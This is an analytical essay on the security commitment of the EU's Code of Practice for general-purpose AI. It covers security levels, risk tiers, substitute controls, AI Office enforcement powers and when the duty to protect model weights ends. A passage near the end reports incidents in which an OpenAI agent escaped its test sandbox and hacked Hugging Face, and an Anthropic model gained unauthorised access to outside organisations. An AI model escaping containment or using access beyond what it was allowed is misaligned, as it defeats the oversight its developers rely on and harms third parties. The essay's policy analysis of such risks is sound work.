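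The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, used this scale directly. Signatories had to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". They had to work towards SL4 and put it in place if they reasonably foresaw threats from OC4 attackers. The drafters said they had received complaints that the second draft's security measures were too prescriptive, so they set the security goal and let signatories choose how to meet it. Measures such as encryption and background checks became "illustrative examples".

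METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a template to show companies what a compliant policy might look like. The template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, followed the third draft of the Code. It set SL3 as the minimum security level, with higher levels for models that posed greater risks.

Four months later, the final Code dropped SL3 from the commitment. It mentions RAND only once, as an example of guidance to which a provider can compare its security in the Model Report. The chairs and vice-chairs did not explain the change in the statement they published with the final chapter. It is also unclear whether industry pressure was responsible. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called the draft overly complex and proposed merging the security commitment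 with others, but did not object to SL3. One plausible reason for dropping SL3 is that the drafters did not want compliance with an EU law to depend on a scale that a foreign institute could revise.

The drafters removed the name of the security level but largely kept the attacker it is meant to stop. Measure 6.1 requires a Security Goal that covers certain attackers, "including" non-state external threats and insider threats, and the glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum. The Code's description of a non-state external threat is almost the same as RAND's OC3. Both describe ten experienced professionals working for several months, with a budget of up to €1 million in the Code and $1 million in RAND's version. In *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), a talk given soon after publication, Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management group SaferAI, described the final requirement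 as "essentially security level three".

Three other changes from the third draft matter more. The final text moved the expectation of "state-of-the-art" security from the commitment itself to a recital. The third draft also protected "associated assets", such as training code and algorithmic insights, which could help a thief build a similar model without the weights. Those assets have almost disappeared from the final security rules. The final text also added an exemption for models that are less capable than an open-weight one.

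In one respect the final version is stricter: the measures that the third draft gave only as examples are now the default.

The Code also keeps a vaguer version of the third draft's rule on SL4. The minimum in Measure 6.1 includes "other expected threat actors". Taken literally, this means a company that expects a state to try to steal its weights must include that state in its Security Goal. The Code sets no threshold for how likely an attack must be before a provider "expects" it. But a company that publicly warns about foreign espionage against AI developers would struggle to explain a goal that covered only criminals.

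### From risk tiers to a Security Goal

Any security above the minimum depends on the provider's Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk. Measure 4.1 requires the provider to define systemic risk tiers for each of the four risks that every signatory must examine. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers don't suit them. The tiers must be measurable and describe what models can do, though they may also take other factors into account. At least one tier must be beyond what the current model has reached, so a provider can't plan only for the models it already has.

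Measurability may prove the most useful of these conditions. Campos pointed out that no company was systematically announcing, for all its risks, the test scores at which it would stop. With a tier such as "significant help with cyberattacks", a company can decide what counts as significant after it has seen the results, which it can't do with a tier such as "completes 70% of a given set of attack tasks".

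Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to describe, in general terms, which safety and security mitigations the provider would need once a model reached each tier. The Framework must also give a range of dates or a probability distribution for when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and explain the assumptions behind this estimate. The AI Office receives the unredacted Framework within five business days of its approval.

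The Code does not say which tier needs which level of security, and reasonable people can disagree about it. The third draft gave an example of a tier for cyber risk: a model that can fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state agency, for no more than human experts would cost. A provider needed SL4 before reaching that tier. METR's template describes almost the same tier but requires only SL3. Both documents state that their examples are not recommendations. But if one provider copied the draft and another copied the template, they could build equally dangerous models and plan for attackers with budgets of $10 million and $1 million respectively.

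The choice between them should depend on the purpose of the security. If a model could do the work of a state's hacking agency, states have an obvious reason to steal it, so SL4 is the better match. But SL4 was not available. The third draft said that mitigations at that level "do not yet exist", and METR made the same point about its own SL4 tier, which is for models that could substantially automate AI research. A provider that honestly matches tiers to attackers may therefore commit itself to security that nobody knows how to build.

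The provider uses these tiers and forecasts to set the Security Goal, which has to reflect expected capabilities as well as current ones. A provider with a modest model on the market and a much stronger one in training should set its goal for the stronger model. If both models are in the same data centres, it will probably need only one goal, since an intruder who gets past the defences could reach either.

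Test results are uncertain, so the provider must also apply a safety margin when it judges whether a risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 lists what the margin has to take into account, including improvements in capability after the test, evaluators' failure to draw out everything the model can do, and mitigations that an attacker might get around. It gives no formula, but a simple one shows the idea. Let s be the model's score, e the amount by which the test may have understated it, g the likely gain before the next test, and T the score that defines the tier. The provider treats the tier as reached if

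s + e + g ≥ T.

A model that scores 62% could reach 73%, because the score may be 5 points too low and the model is likely to gain another 6. If the tier starts at 70%, the provider should already have the stronger security in place, even though the model has never scored above 62% on a test.

Finally, Measure 6.2 lets providers phase in their security "in line with the increase in model capabilities". A provider does not have to protect the first weak checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) as strongly as the finished model. The third draft had a similar rule, which the drafters said would let companies prioritize later checkpoints over earlier ones. In both versions the timetable depends on the model's capabilities, so a full engineering schedule or a late hardware delivery does not justify postponing a control that the model already needs.

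This leaves some doubt about the minimum level of security. A provider's goal must always name professional hackers and insiders, but staging implies that the provider need not have every control against them from the start. The two rules are consistent if the goal sets the security the provider must eventually reach and the risk from the current checkpoint determines how soon. On that reading, a provider can delay a control only while theft of the current checkpoint would be an acceptable risk without it.

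### When a tier will arrive before its controls

The Code's third draft notes that some mitigations, particularly in security, may take up to a year to put in place. Models can improve faster than that, so a provider may forecast that a model will need stronger security before the provider can finish building it.

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a provider estimates that the model it is training will reach a higher cyber tier on 1 June. Under its Framework, that tier requires new hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the model is running. The hardware will take six months to install, so it will be ready on 1 August. For two months the provider would hold weights with less protection than its own Framework requires.

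The real gap is probably longer. If 1 June is the provider's median estimate, there is an even chance that the model will reach the tier sooner. If the earliest plausible date is 1 May, the gap could be three months, and the provider should have started work six months before that date, on 1 November 2026. In general, a provider should allow at least the full installation time before the earliest date the model could plausibly reach the tier. The Code allows forecasts as probability distributions but doesn't say which point on the distribution a provider should plan for, though the safety margin is a reason to choose an early one.

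Measure 4.2 applies from February, before any test shows that the model has reached the tier. It covers risks that a provider can reasonably foresee will "soon" be unacceptable as well as those that already are. The provider has to make sure that the risk is acceptable, and will stay so, before it proceeds with development, release or use. It has several ways to do this:

- It can pause training at a checkpoint that is safely below the tier and continue on 1 August. This is the surest option and costs about three months.
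- It can strengthen security with interim controls. For example, it could move the training run to a smaller, isolated part of the data centre, cut the number of people with access from 200 to 15, and require two of them to approve any transfer of the weights. This works only if the interim controls really do keep the risk of theft acceptable.
- It can try to keep the model below the tier. METR's template suggests filtering hazardous chemical and biological data out of the training set. That would be harder for cyber risk, because the skills that help a model attack software are largely the ones that help it write software.
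- It can assess the model again. Better tests may show that the tier is further away than the provider thought, or closer.

Withholding a model from the market, one of the possible responses listed in Measure 4.2, works well against customers who might misuse it but would not be enough to prevent theft. The weights are worth stealing as soon as the provider has trained them, and a thief can take them from a poorly protected server whether or not the model has been released.

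The provider also cannot carry on as before and report the gap. By June the AI Office would have the provider's own Framework, which states that the tier requires the new hardware. The provider could amend the Framework, but it would have to record what it changed and why, and lowering the standard two months before a deadline would raise questions.

Anthropic's policy at the time allowed the company to use short-term mitigations instead of stopping if it reached a threshold before its long-term mitigations were ready. Campos thought the Code would rule this out, which is right if the short-term measures leave an unacceptable risk. If they reduce the risk enough, however, Measure 4.2 does not require the provider to wait for the long-term ones.

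Anthropic has also shown how a company can avoid the gap. Its policy groups protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Early in 2025, it judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need the third level, ASL-3, but that models would soon approach the threshold, which concerned helping people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. It began preparing at once, and in May it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having established that the model needed it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that assessments take longer as models get closer to a threshold, and that the company wanted time to improve the protections before they became essential.

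Anthropic's limit on the rate at which data could leave its systems, one of those protections, shows why early work is worthwhile. At 100 megabits per second, a thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 22 hours. At one megabit per second, the same copy would take about three months, giving the security team far longer to notice. But a company that imposes such a limit must first find every legitimate process that moves large amounts of data and change how it works, which is hard to do quickly.

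### How companies link security to capability

Several large developers had policies of this kind before the Code existed. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares each measure in the Code's third draft with what leading companies had published. The comparison shows which promises companies had already made, but not whether they kept them.

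The policies use different scales. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, attaches a RAND level to each of its thresholds. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. SL2 is designed to stop a lone professional with $10,000. Google has signed the Code, so for any model that Commitment 6 covers, its Security Goal has to be higher than its own framework recommends for those two thresholds. (Its actual security may well be better than the recommendation.)

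OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two main levels and doesn't use RAND's scale. A model with "High" capability needs a matching standard of security controls. OpenAI had not yet specified controls for "Critical" capability, and it promised to halt further development of a model with that capability until it had. That promise is close to what Measure 4.2 requires.

Anthropic has moved in the other direction. Its earlier policy committed it to pause if it could not implement the required mitigations before a model reached the next level. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy in February. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the new version drops the commitment to pause and turns some mitigations, including SL4, into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not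 lower any protections it already had. The company argued that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a careful developer that stops alone may fall behind. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still opens with industry-wide recommendations and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

The argument has some force, but Measure 4.2 of the Code forbids a signatory to proceed with an unacceptable risk, even if its rivals are less careful. Anthropic is a signatory, so the change to its voluntary policy does not release it from that rule. It could try to take competition into account when it defines acceptable risk, but it would then have to explain to the AI Office how a competitor's conduct makes the theft of its own model less harmful. That would be difficult unless the competitor had a similar model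 that was just as easy to steal.

Mistral, like every signatory with a systemic-risk model, also has to write a Framework. The Code requires a public summary only to the extent needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and a company may leave out details that would weaken its security or reveal commercial secrets. The AI Office can therefore compare companies much more thoroughly than outsiders can.

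### Whether providers should set their own level

Defenders of the Code's approach argue that rules about results last longer than rules about methods. A list of required products would soon be out of date, and companies could comply with it while leaving other routes of attack open. Campos made the related point that every detailed measure in the Code serves a broader commitment to keep risk acceptable, so a company gains little by satisfying a measure in a way that defeats its purpose.

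This is a good argument for letting providers choose their methods, but a weaker one for letting them choose the level of security. A rule can set the level without prescribing how to reach it, as the third draft did with SL3.

A better argument for flexibility is that nobody yet knows what the higher levels should require. If the Code had demanded SL4 for certain models in 2025, companies would have had to stop developing them or pretend to comply. Some people would have welcomed a stop, but the Code is voluntary, and companies could have refused to sign it.

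The main objection is that a company has an interest in setting its own standard low, particularly just before a release. Campos gave the example of Anthropic, which he said removed insider threats from its ASL-3 standard ten days before it released Opus 4. Anthropic said it did this because its view of the risk had changed. Campos accepted that this might be partly true but suspected that the company had found protection against insiders harder than it expected, since it means assuming that any employee might be compromised. He still thought it better to change the commitment than to break it.

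A signatory could not make the same change to its Security Goal, because the minimum includes insiders. But the minimum would not have stopped Anthropic from turning SL4 into a recommendation. Beyond criminals and insiders, the only limits are the vague reference to "other expected threat actors" and the provider's own account of acceptable risk. Companies therefore have the most freedom with their most dangerous models, the ones that states are most likely to want.

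The lack of a common scale makes this worse. The second draft required companies to define their risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The drafters removed this requirement from the third draft because it conflicted with the freedom to define tiers in different ways. They also dropped a later requirement that each company identify at least one tier at which the risk would be unacceptable. The final text requires only that companies define at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Two companies can therefore both comply even if only one of them names a clear stopping point.

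Providers also have an incentive to define vague tiers and make modest promises, because precise tiers, honest forecasts and a promise of strong security for each tier would give the AI Office more to hold them to. The requirement to justify the tiers is meant to prevent this, but it depends on officials being able to tell a weak justification from a strong one.

Other dangerous industries rely less on companies' own judgement. RAND has studied how regulators enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, as a guide to what governments could do about AI. AI developers have not had the decades those sectors had to learn what good security looks like. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety and security chapter as a minimum standard that may influence expectations elsewhere. If it does, other countries could also copy its weakness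 on state attackers.

The AI Office could reduce the problem without rewriting the Code. It receives every signatory's Framework in full, so it can see when two companies describe the same capability but plan for very different attackers. It could ask the company with the lower standard to explain the difference, and publish guidance on the security level it expects for particular capabilities, such as the automation of state-level cyberattacks. Companies would still choose their own methods, but a company that planned for criminal attackers would need a good reason if its competitors planned for state attackers.

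## Replacing a listed measure and justifying the choice to the AI Office

After setting its Security Goal, a provider must choose controls to meet it. Appendix 4 of the Code lists 25 mitigation objectives, with means of achieving each. The provider may replace the listed means without asking permission, as long as the substitute achieves the same objective and the provider explains how in its Model Report. The AI Office can question the substitute afterwards.

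### What a provider may replace

Under Measure 6.2, signatories that deviate from a listed measure "will implement alternative security mitigations that achieve the respective mitigation objectives". The measure gives a provider's "organisational context and digital infrastructure" only as examples of reasons for deviating, so a provider may deviate for other reasons if its alternatives achieve those objectives.

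Some substitutions are easy to defend. Appendix 4.1 lists policies on removable media to reduce the risk of malware from portable devices. A company could instead disable USB storage on every laptop, which works even if employees haven't read the policy. Appendix 4.2 requires encryption keys to be on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in an individual computer. A company that keeps its keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can serve a whole data centre, should have little trouble justifying that choice.

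The word "respective" means a provider can't offset a failure on one objective by doing better on another. Excellent guards at the data centre don't make up for a missing email filter, because guards don't stop phishing.

The wording of each objective also affects how effective a substitute has to be. Seven of the 25 objectives call for "prevention" and eight for "reduction of the risk". Since no control stops every attack, a sensible test for "prevention" is whether the attackers named in the Security Goal would be very unlikely to succeed. But a control that only detects an intruder after the event could not replace a preventive measure by itself.

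A few objectives are so close to the listed measure that they allow almost no alternative. One objective is "independent external validation" of security, and the listed measure is independent external reviews. An internal audit team can't meet that objective. By contrast, many different tools could meet the objective of "detection of suspicious or malicious activity".

Measure 6.2 does not expressly require a substitute to be as good as the measure it replaces. Recital (f) uses "equal or superior" outcomes as the standard for recognising more efficient methods, which then merit "consideration for wider adoption". On this wording, a provider could use a somewhat weaker substitute that still achieves the objective. A substitute that is at least equal would be easier to defend, since the drafters evidently thought the listed measure was good enough.

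Using all 25 listed measures does not guarantee compliance either, because a provider could do so and still fall short of its Security Goal. Under Measure 8.1, on responsibility for risk within a company, a company is presumed to comply if it adopts a particular structure, but Measure 6.2 contains no such presumption.

### Measures that apply "as appropriate"

Five of the listed measures contain their own qualifier, so a provider can sometimes do less without departing from the list at all.

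| Objective | Measure that applies "as appropriate" |
|---|---|
| Prevent access to weights in transit and in storage | Encryption with at least 256-bit security and keys on a TPM |
| Prevent access to weights during use | Confidential computing, which isolates them inside the processor |
| Validate security externally, if internal expertise is inadequate | Regular independent reviews |
| Validate access controls and find gaps | Frequent red-teaming (simulated attacks) |
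| Validate network software | Public rewards for people who find bugs |

For example, a provider whose only covered model is well below its next risk tier might commission a simulated attack once a year instead of every three months. If that frequency is appropriate, the provider has followed the listed measure and needs no substitute, so it doesn't have to give the AI Office the specific justification required for a departure. It must still explain how its security as a whole meets the Security Goal.

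The Code doesn't say how much less is too little. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), an analysis of Commitment 8, offers a method for such questions, based on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies the general EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, under which a reading should give a provision practical effect. The analysis is about who manages risk inside a company, but its method works equally well for Appendix 4.

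The qualifier "as appropriate" appears in five of the listed measures and in none of the objectives, so a provider that decides against confidential computing must still prevent unauthorised access to weights during use. The other 20 measures have no such qualifier, which suggests that the drafters chose the five deliberately and that a provider shouldn't read the qualifier into the rest.

The chapter aims to assess and mitigate systemic risk, so a reason for doing less should concern risk. A provider could argue that the servers in question hold only a weak early checkpoint, but not that its budget is tight. Proportionality helps the provider here, since it doesn't need to add a second control where the first already reduces the risk enough.

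Under the principle of *effet utile*, each provision should be read so that it has some effect. The entry on confidential computing would require nothing if a provider could call it inappropriate just because it was inconvenient, and the words "as appropriate" would add nothing if every reduction required a full substitute. The best reading is probably that a provider can do less than the list specifies, without adding a substitute, when the risk is low enough or its other controls already achieve the objective. Otherwise it has departed from the list and must justify that.

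External reviews are a special case because the objective itself applies only "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a provider with a strong security team may not need outside reviewers. But the provider judges its own expertise, and a team that lacks expertise will struggle to recognize that. A cautious provider would get at least one outside opinion before relying on this condition.

### Writing the justification

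Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to describe the Security Goal, all the security mitigations, and how they meet the goal. For each departure from the list, the provider must also justify how its alternative achieves the objective. The Code provides no form for this, but a good justification would involve five steps:

1. Name the objective in the Code's own words. "Data-centre security" is too vague to test.
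2. State the departure, including which systems it affects. "Our 4,000 older chips do not use confidential computing" tells an official much more than "we use confidential computing where feasible".
3. Describe the alternative as it works now. Measure 7.3 refers to alternatives that signatories "have implemented", so a plan isn't enough. Plans for the next six months belong in another part of the report.
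4. Give evidence that the alternative works, preferably from people who didn't build it.
5. Record who made the decision, when, what else they considered, and what would make them change it.

The provider has to explain how the alternative works but not why it wanted one. Giving a reason is still wise, because the AI Office is likely to ask.

Providing evidence is the hardest part because the Code sets no standard of proof. The effort put into a test should be somewhat comparable to that of the attackers in the Security Goal, who include at least ten professionals working for several months. If "several" means four, that is at least 40 person-months, whereas two testers working for two weeks provide about one. A provider can partly make up the difference by giving its testers a head start, such as an employee's account and the system's documentation.

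The fifth step serves the record-keeping duty in Measure 10.1. Signatories may wait to gather these records until the AI Office requests them. That saves work, but a memo written in 2028 about a decision made in 2026 is weak evidence of what the company knew at the time. Measure 10.1 also has a separate list of documents that signatories must draw up in detail, which oddly includes safety mitigations but not security mitigations. The same measure requires signatories to retain "documentation" for at least ten years after release. It is unclear whether this covers the records of security decisions, but keeping them takes little effort.

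The justification may reach the AI Office late. The Model Report is due when the model goes on the market, but a provider acting in good faith may delay it by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim version. The interim version must explain why the risks are acceptable but needn't include security details. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the provider has to tell the AI Office that it lacks a listed control. Since Commitment 6 also covers training, the control may have been missing for months before the model went on the market. The AI Office will usually have the provider's Framework earlier, but the Framework describes mitigations only at a high level.

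A justification can also go out of date. Measure 7.2 requires the provider to list in its Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which its case for acceptable risk would fail. If that case depends on a substitute measure, the list should include a serious flaw in the substitute. If someone finds such a flaw, the provider must update the report and give the AI Office access to the updated version within five business days of approving the update.

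Smaller firms may put less detail in their Model Reports, so they can shorten the justification, but they still have to include it. A firm with 30 employees might describe a substitute measure in two pages and support it with one outside test.

Such a firm may benefit more from the freedom to use different measures. Appendix 4.5, for instance, lists periodic integrity tests of staff as a way to check protections against insiders. A covert test is hard to run when the only six people with access to the weights sit in the same room. The firm could instead have an outside tester try to copy the weights through one employee's account, with that employee's consent.

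### Older chips without trusted execution environments

A hypothetical provider runs its best model on 4,000 chips that do not support confidential computing and will take 14 months to replace. Its Security Goal covers insiders and professional criminals, but the provider does not expect an attack by a state.

The missing feature matters because a chip generally has to decrypt weights before it can compute with them. Anyone who controls the server's operating system can then normally read the weights from memory, even if the disk is encrypted. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of the processor that the operating system cannot read. Before the weights arrive, the hardware measures the software inside the environment and signs the result with a built-in key, a process called attestation. A separate server checks the signature and releases the decryption key only if the software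 is on an approved list, so an administrator who tampers with the software doesn't get the key.

The provider might argue that "as appropriate" excuses it because its chips can't do this. That is a poor argument. The Code defines "appropriate" by what a measure is meant to achieve, and the provider's choice of chips doesn't change that. The weights are valuable, and nothing else yet prevents an administrator from reading them. The provider should treat this as a departure and offer an alternative:

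- The servers run only the model, so no other team's software shares their memory.
- Nobody can log in to them. Every change arrives as a signed software package that two people from different teams have approved.
- A TPM in each server measures the software at start-up, and the server gets the decryption key only if the measurement is correct. This does part of the work of attestation, although the operating system can still read the memory.
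- The servers are in locked cages with sensors that cut the power if someone opens them.

The provider shouldn't count its limits on output rates as part of the alternative, because they slow down a thief who is removing the weights, while the objective is to prevent access. Rate limits are also a listed method under Appendix 4.3, so the provider probably has to use them anyway.

For evidence, the provider gives eight outside testers an engineer's account, full documentation and ten weeks. They manage to read the weights once, using a debugging tool that someone had left in a software package. The provider removes the tool, blocks any package that contains it, and has the testers try again, but they fail. The provider includes both results in its Model Report because leaving out the first would make the report less informative and less convincing.

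This alternative may well pass. Its main weakness is that an intruder who exploits a flaw in the operating system can still read the weights, which a trusted execution environment is designed to prevent. The AI Office should therefore ask how much software runs on these servers and how quickly the provider fixes flaws in it. The alternative would be much harder to defend if the Security Goal included protection against a state agency, which might know of flaws nobody else has found. Two dishonest approvers could also install malicious software, though they could do much the same with a trusted execution environment if they controlled the approved list.

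### Skipping background checks to save money

Another provider has 300 contractors who could get access to its unreleased weights. Appendix 4.4 lists background checks on such people. At €400 each, the checks would cost €120,000, so the provider skips them. In its Model Report, the provider explains that checks rarely find anything, that it has never had a dishonest contractor, and that it spent the money on better encryption.

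A provider that doesn't check its contractors can't justify this by citing encryption and its own clean record, because neither is a substitute for the checks. The objective is to protect the weights from hostile people who try to get a job with access to them. Encryption doesn't achieve that, since a contractor with legitimate access can often use the decrypted weights. A clean record is weak evidence because a company that doesn't check its contractors might not know whether one of them is dishonest.

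Cost was an acceptable reason to look for an alternative. If only 40 of the contractors need access to the weights, the provider could remove any means of access for the other 260 and check the 40 for €16,000. This would still follow the listed measure, which covers only people who have access or might reasonably obtain it. It would save €104,000 and probably improve security, since fewer people could steal the weights.

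A provider has a better reason to depart from the list if its country's employment law restricts background checks, but it still needs an alternative. It might verify identities and references, keep new staff away from the weights for their first six months, and require a second person's approval for any access after that.

### What the AI Office sees and can demand

Providers send both the Framework and the Model Report to the AI Office unredacted, except where national security law requires them to remove details. For a company outside the EU, that exception could conceivably cover some of the security details that officials most need. According to the European Commission, providers submit documents through EU SEND, a platform that keeps them confidential.

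If the documents aren't enough, the AI Act gives the Commission three further powers. *Article 91* lets it request the documents the Act requires and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. For the provider with older chips, that could include the testers' full report and the record of who approved the alternative.

The AI Office can then evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires it to consult the AI Board first and lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do the work. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may extend to the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and everything that the provider's own employees can reach. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to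 the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Officials could therefore test a provider's claim that nobody can read the weights from memory.

Such an inspection creates a security risk. The Commission may require a provider to turn off logs that could track the Commission's access, while Appendix 4.2 lists alerts as a protection against unauthorised copying. An attacker who impersonated or bribed an inspector would therefore have an unusually good opportunity to copy the model. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring independent experts to maintain security protocols, which the Commission must assess before appointing them.

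The AI Office has limited power to order security improvements. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes it as able to require a provider to comply with its obligations, but according to the European Commission's *Article 93*, that general power covers only Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. The cybersecurity duty is in Article 55, so to request a particular security improvement, the Commission must first carry out an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". Missing background checks at one company might not raise that level of concern.

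The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but neither withdrawing a model nor withholding it from the market protects its weights from theft. The threat of withdrawal is more useful, because it gives the provider a strong reason to negotiate. If the provider offers to improve its security during those talks, the Commission can make the offer legally binding.

Prighter's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for misleading answers as for breaches of the Act. A provider that exaggerates its test results in reply to a formal request therefore risks as large a fine as one whose security is inadequate. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, it can block a model from the market while it investigates.

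How often it will use these powers depends partly on staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that would exercise them had 36 people in July 2026. In the statement that Zacherl reproduces, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Safety unit. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

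The unit's 36 people can read what providers submit. If 15 providers each explain how they meet 25 objectives, that makes 375 explanations, or about ten per person. Testing those explanations would take much longer. The eight testers in the example above spent 80 person-weeks on one substitute at one company, which is more than two weeks of work for the whole unit. The AI Office can hire experts, but it will have to accept most explanations without testing them.

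### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

Security was among the main subjects of the Commission's questions to AI developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers protected their models and physical infrastructure, and how they stopped people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked about outside evaluators' access and how companies monitor the use of their models. Some providers did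 not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

That is consistent with the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, which calls technical dialogue with providers the "first tool of choice". Formal powers are for cases where dialogue isn't enough. A provider with an unusual substitute measure would therefore do well to raise it early, while the discussion is still informal.

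Two incidents from the summer have since tested this approach. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent requests to both companies because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient. These may be the same requests as those of August, since the subjects match. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents.

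The OpenAI case is relevant to Appendix 4 even though the reports don't mention stolen weights. The appendix lists sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems, as the measure against a model copying itself out. OpenAI's models were in what Stan describes as a secure test environment, and they got out through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. A provider that relies on a sandbox should therefore be as ready to show that it works as one that relies on a substitute, although the Code requires a specific justification only for the substitute.

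The Commission's tone has also hardened. On 11 September a spokesperson told AI companies to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalls in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### Providers that have not signed

A provider outside the Code isn't bound by Appendix 4 or its objectives. It has to argue that its own methods give its models adequate cybersecurity, and the European Commission assesses the argument. It also has to report its measures to the AI Office, as BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains.

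Non-signatories have more freedom, but they must justify their whole approach, while a signatory needs a special justification only where it departs from the list. A non-signatory could organise its case around a recognised security standard, but the officials who read it will know the Code well. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code also informs how the Commission assesses alternatives from companies that haven't signed. The most persuasive approach is probably for the provider to compare its controls with the 25 objectives and explain any gaps.

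It should also expect more questions. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories "increased trust" and warns others to expect more requests for information and access, as quoted by Skadden (2025). For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the Code, according to BCLP. Article 101, as published by the Future of Life Institute, also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

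### Whether providers define their own standard

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers justify conduct and criteria they set themselves. Even where the Code requires a justification, providers decide what counts as adequate and how much to explain. GovAI found a similar problem with biological risks, where providers' evaluations are hard to compare because their methods and reporting formats differ.

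The criticism is strongest for the Security Goal, because the provider chooses which attackers to include above the minimum. It is weaker for substitutes, because the Code sets the objective. The provider that skipped background checks couldn't redefine that objective to suit itself. But the provider does control the evidence, and Martino Lena is right about that. One company might support a substitute with ten weeks of hostile testing and another with a paragraph of assurances, and Measure 7.3 doesn't clearly rule out the paragraph as insufficient.

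There are good reasons not to fix this by making the listed measures compulsory. Providers have different hardware, and some substitutes are better than the listed measures. A compulsory list would have forced the provider with older chips to stop using them for 14 months, even if its alternative kept every realistic attacker out. Martino Lena also accepts that fixed standards may be the wrong target when the technology changes quickly. She proposes instead that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points where developers make judgement calls, so that it can compare their choices.

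Something similar would suit Appendix 4. The AI Office could issue a standard form with fields for the objective, the departure from the listed measure, the alternative, the test and its result, and the date. It could then easily see which companies had tested their substitutes. The form could be public, but completed forms should stay confidential, because a list of the controls each company lacks would be very useful to a thief.

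Until then, providers may work out a common standard among themselves. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* suggests that the Commission may be hoping for such a consensus on risk frameworks. That could work for security if companies copy the most careful among them. But "best practice" in the Code means what providers accept as best, so if most of them settle for weak evidence, a company that does the same can claim to follow best practice. The AI Office has the best chance of preventing this now, while it is reading the first answers and companies are still learning what it will accept.

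## Working out when the duty to protect a model ends

A provider must keep its security controls, whether it took them from the Code's list or chose its own, until the model's weights are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Many companies will rarely do either. Publishing one version of a model probably doesn't end the duty for its other versions, and Anthropic has promised not to delete the models it releases. Publishing the weights may also not end the duty under the AI Act itself, because Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate security and makes no exception for open weights.

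Under the glossary in Zacherl's edition of the Code, retiring a model from sale ends post-market monitoring, but it does not end the duty to protect the model under Commitment 6. A company can therefore stop tracking how people use an old model years before it is allowed to stop protecting the weights.

### Full protection until the moment of release

Most of Appendix 4 is meant to keep the model's weights secret. Once anyone can download the weights, encrypting the provider's own copy no longer does this, and a thief who breaks into the data centre gets only a file they could have downloaded.

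Until then the provider owes full protection, even if it has announced the release date. Measure 6.2 lets providers phase in security as capabilities grow, but not reduce it as publication approaches. This makes sense because the provider may still cancel the release. Measure 4.2 allows it to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, and the last round of tests may show that they aren't. An early theft would also give attackers a head start on anyone preparing defences.

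Tampering is a particular danger in the last few days before publication. If an intruder alters the weights then, everyone who downloads the model gets the altered version, and the provider can't correct the copies on other people's machines.

Launching a model through an API doesn't end the duty to protect its weights, because the end clause keeps that duty in force until the public can download them. Measure 5.1 lists holding back the weights "initially" as one way to make a release safer, so a provider might offer a model through an API for six months before deciding whether to publish the weights. Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 protect "unreleased" parameters, a word the Code doesn't define. One could argue that the parameters are no longer unreleased once the API launches, but the end clause rules out that reading.

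### A model family on release day

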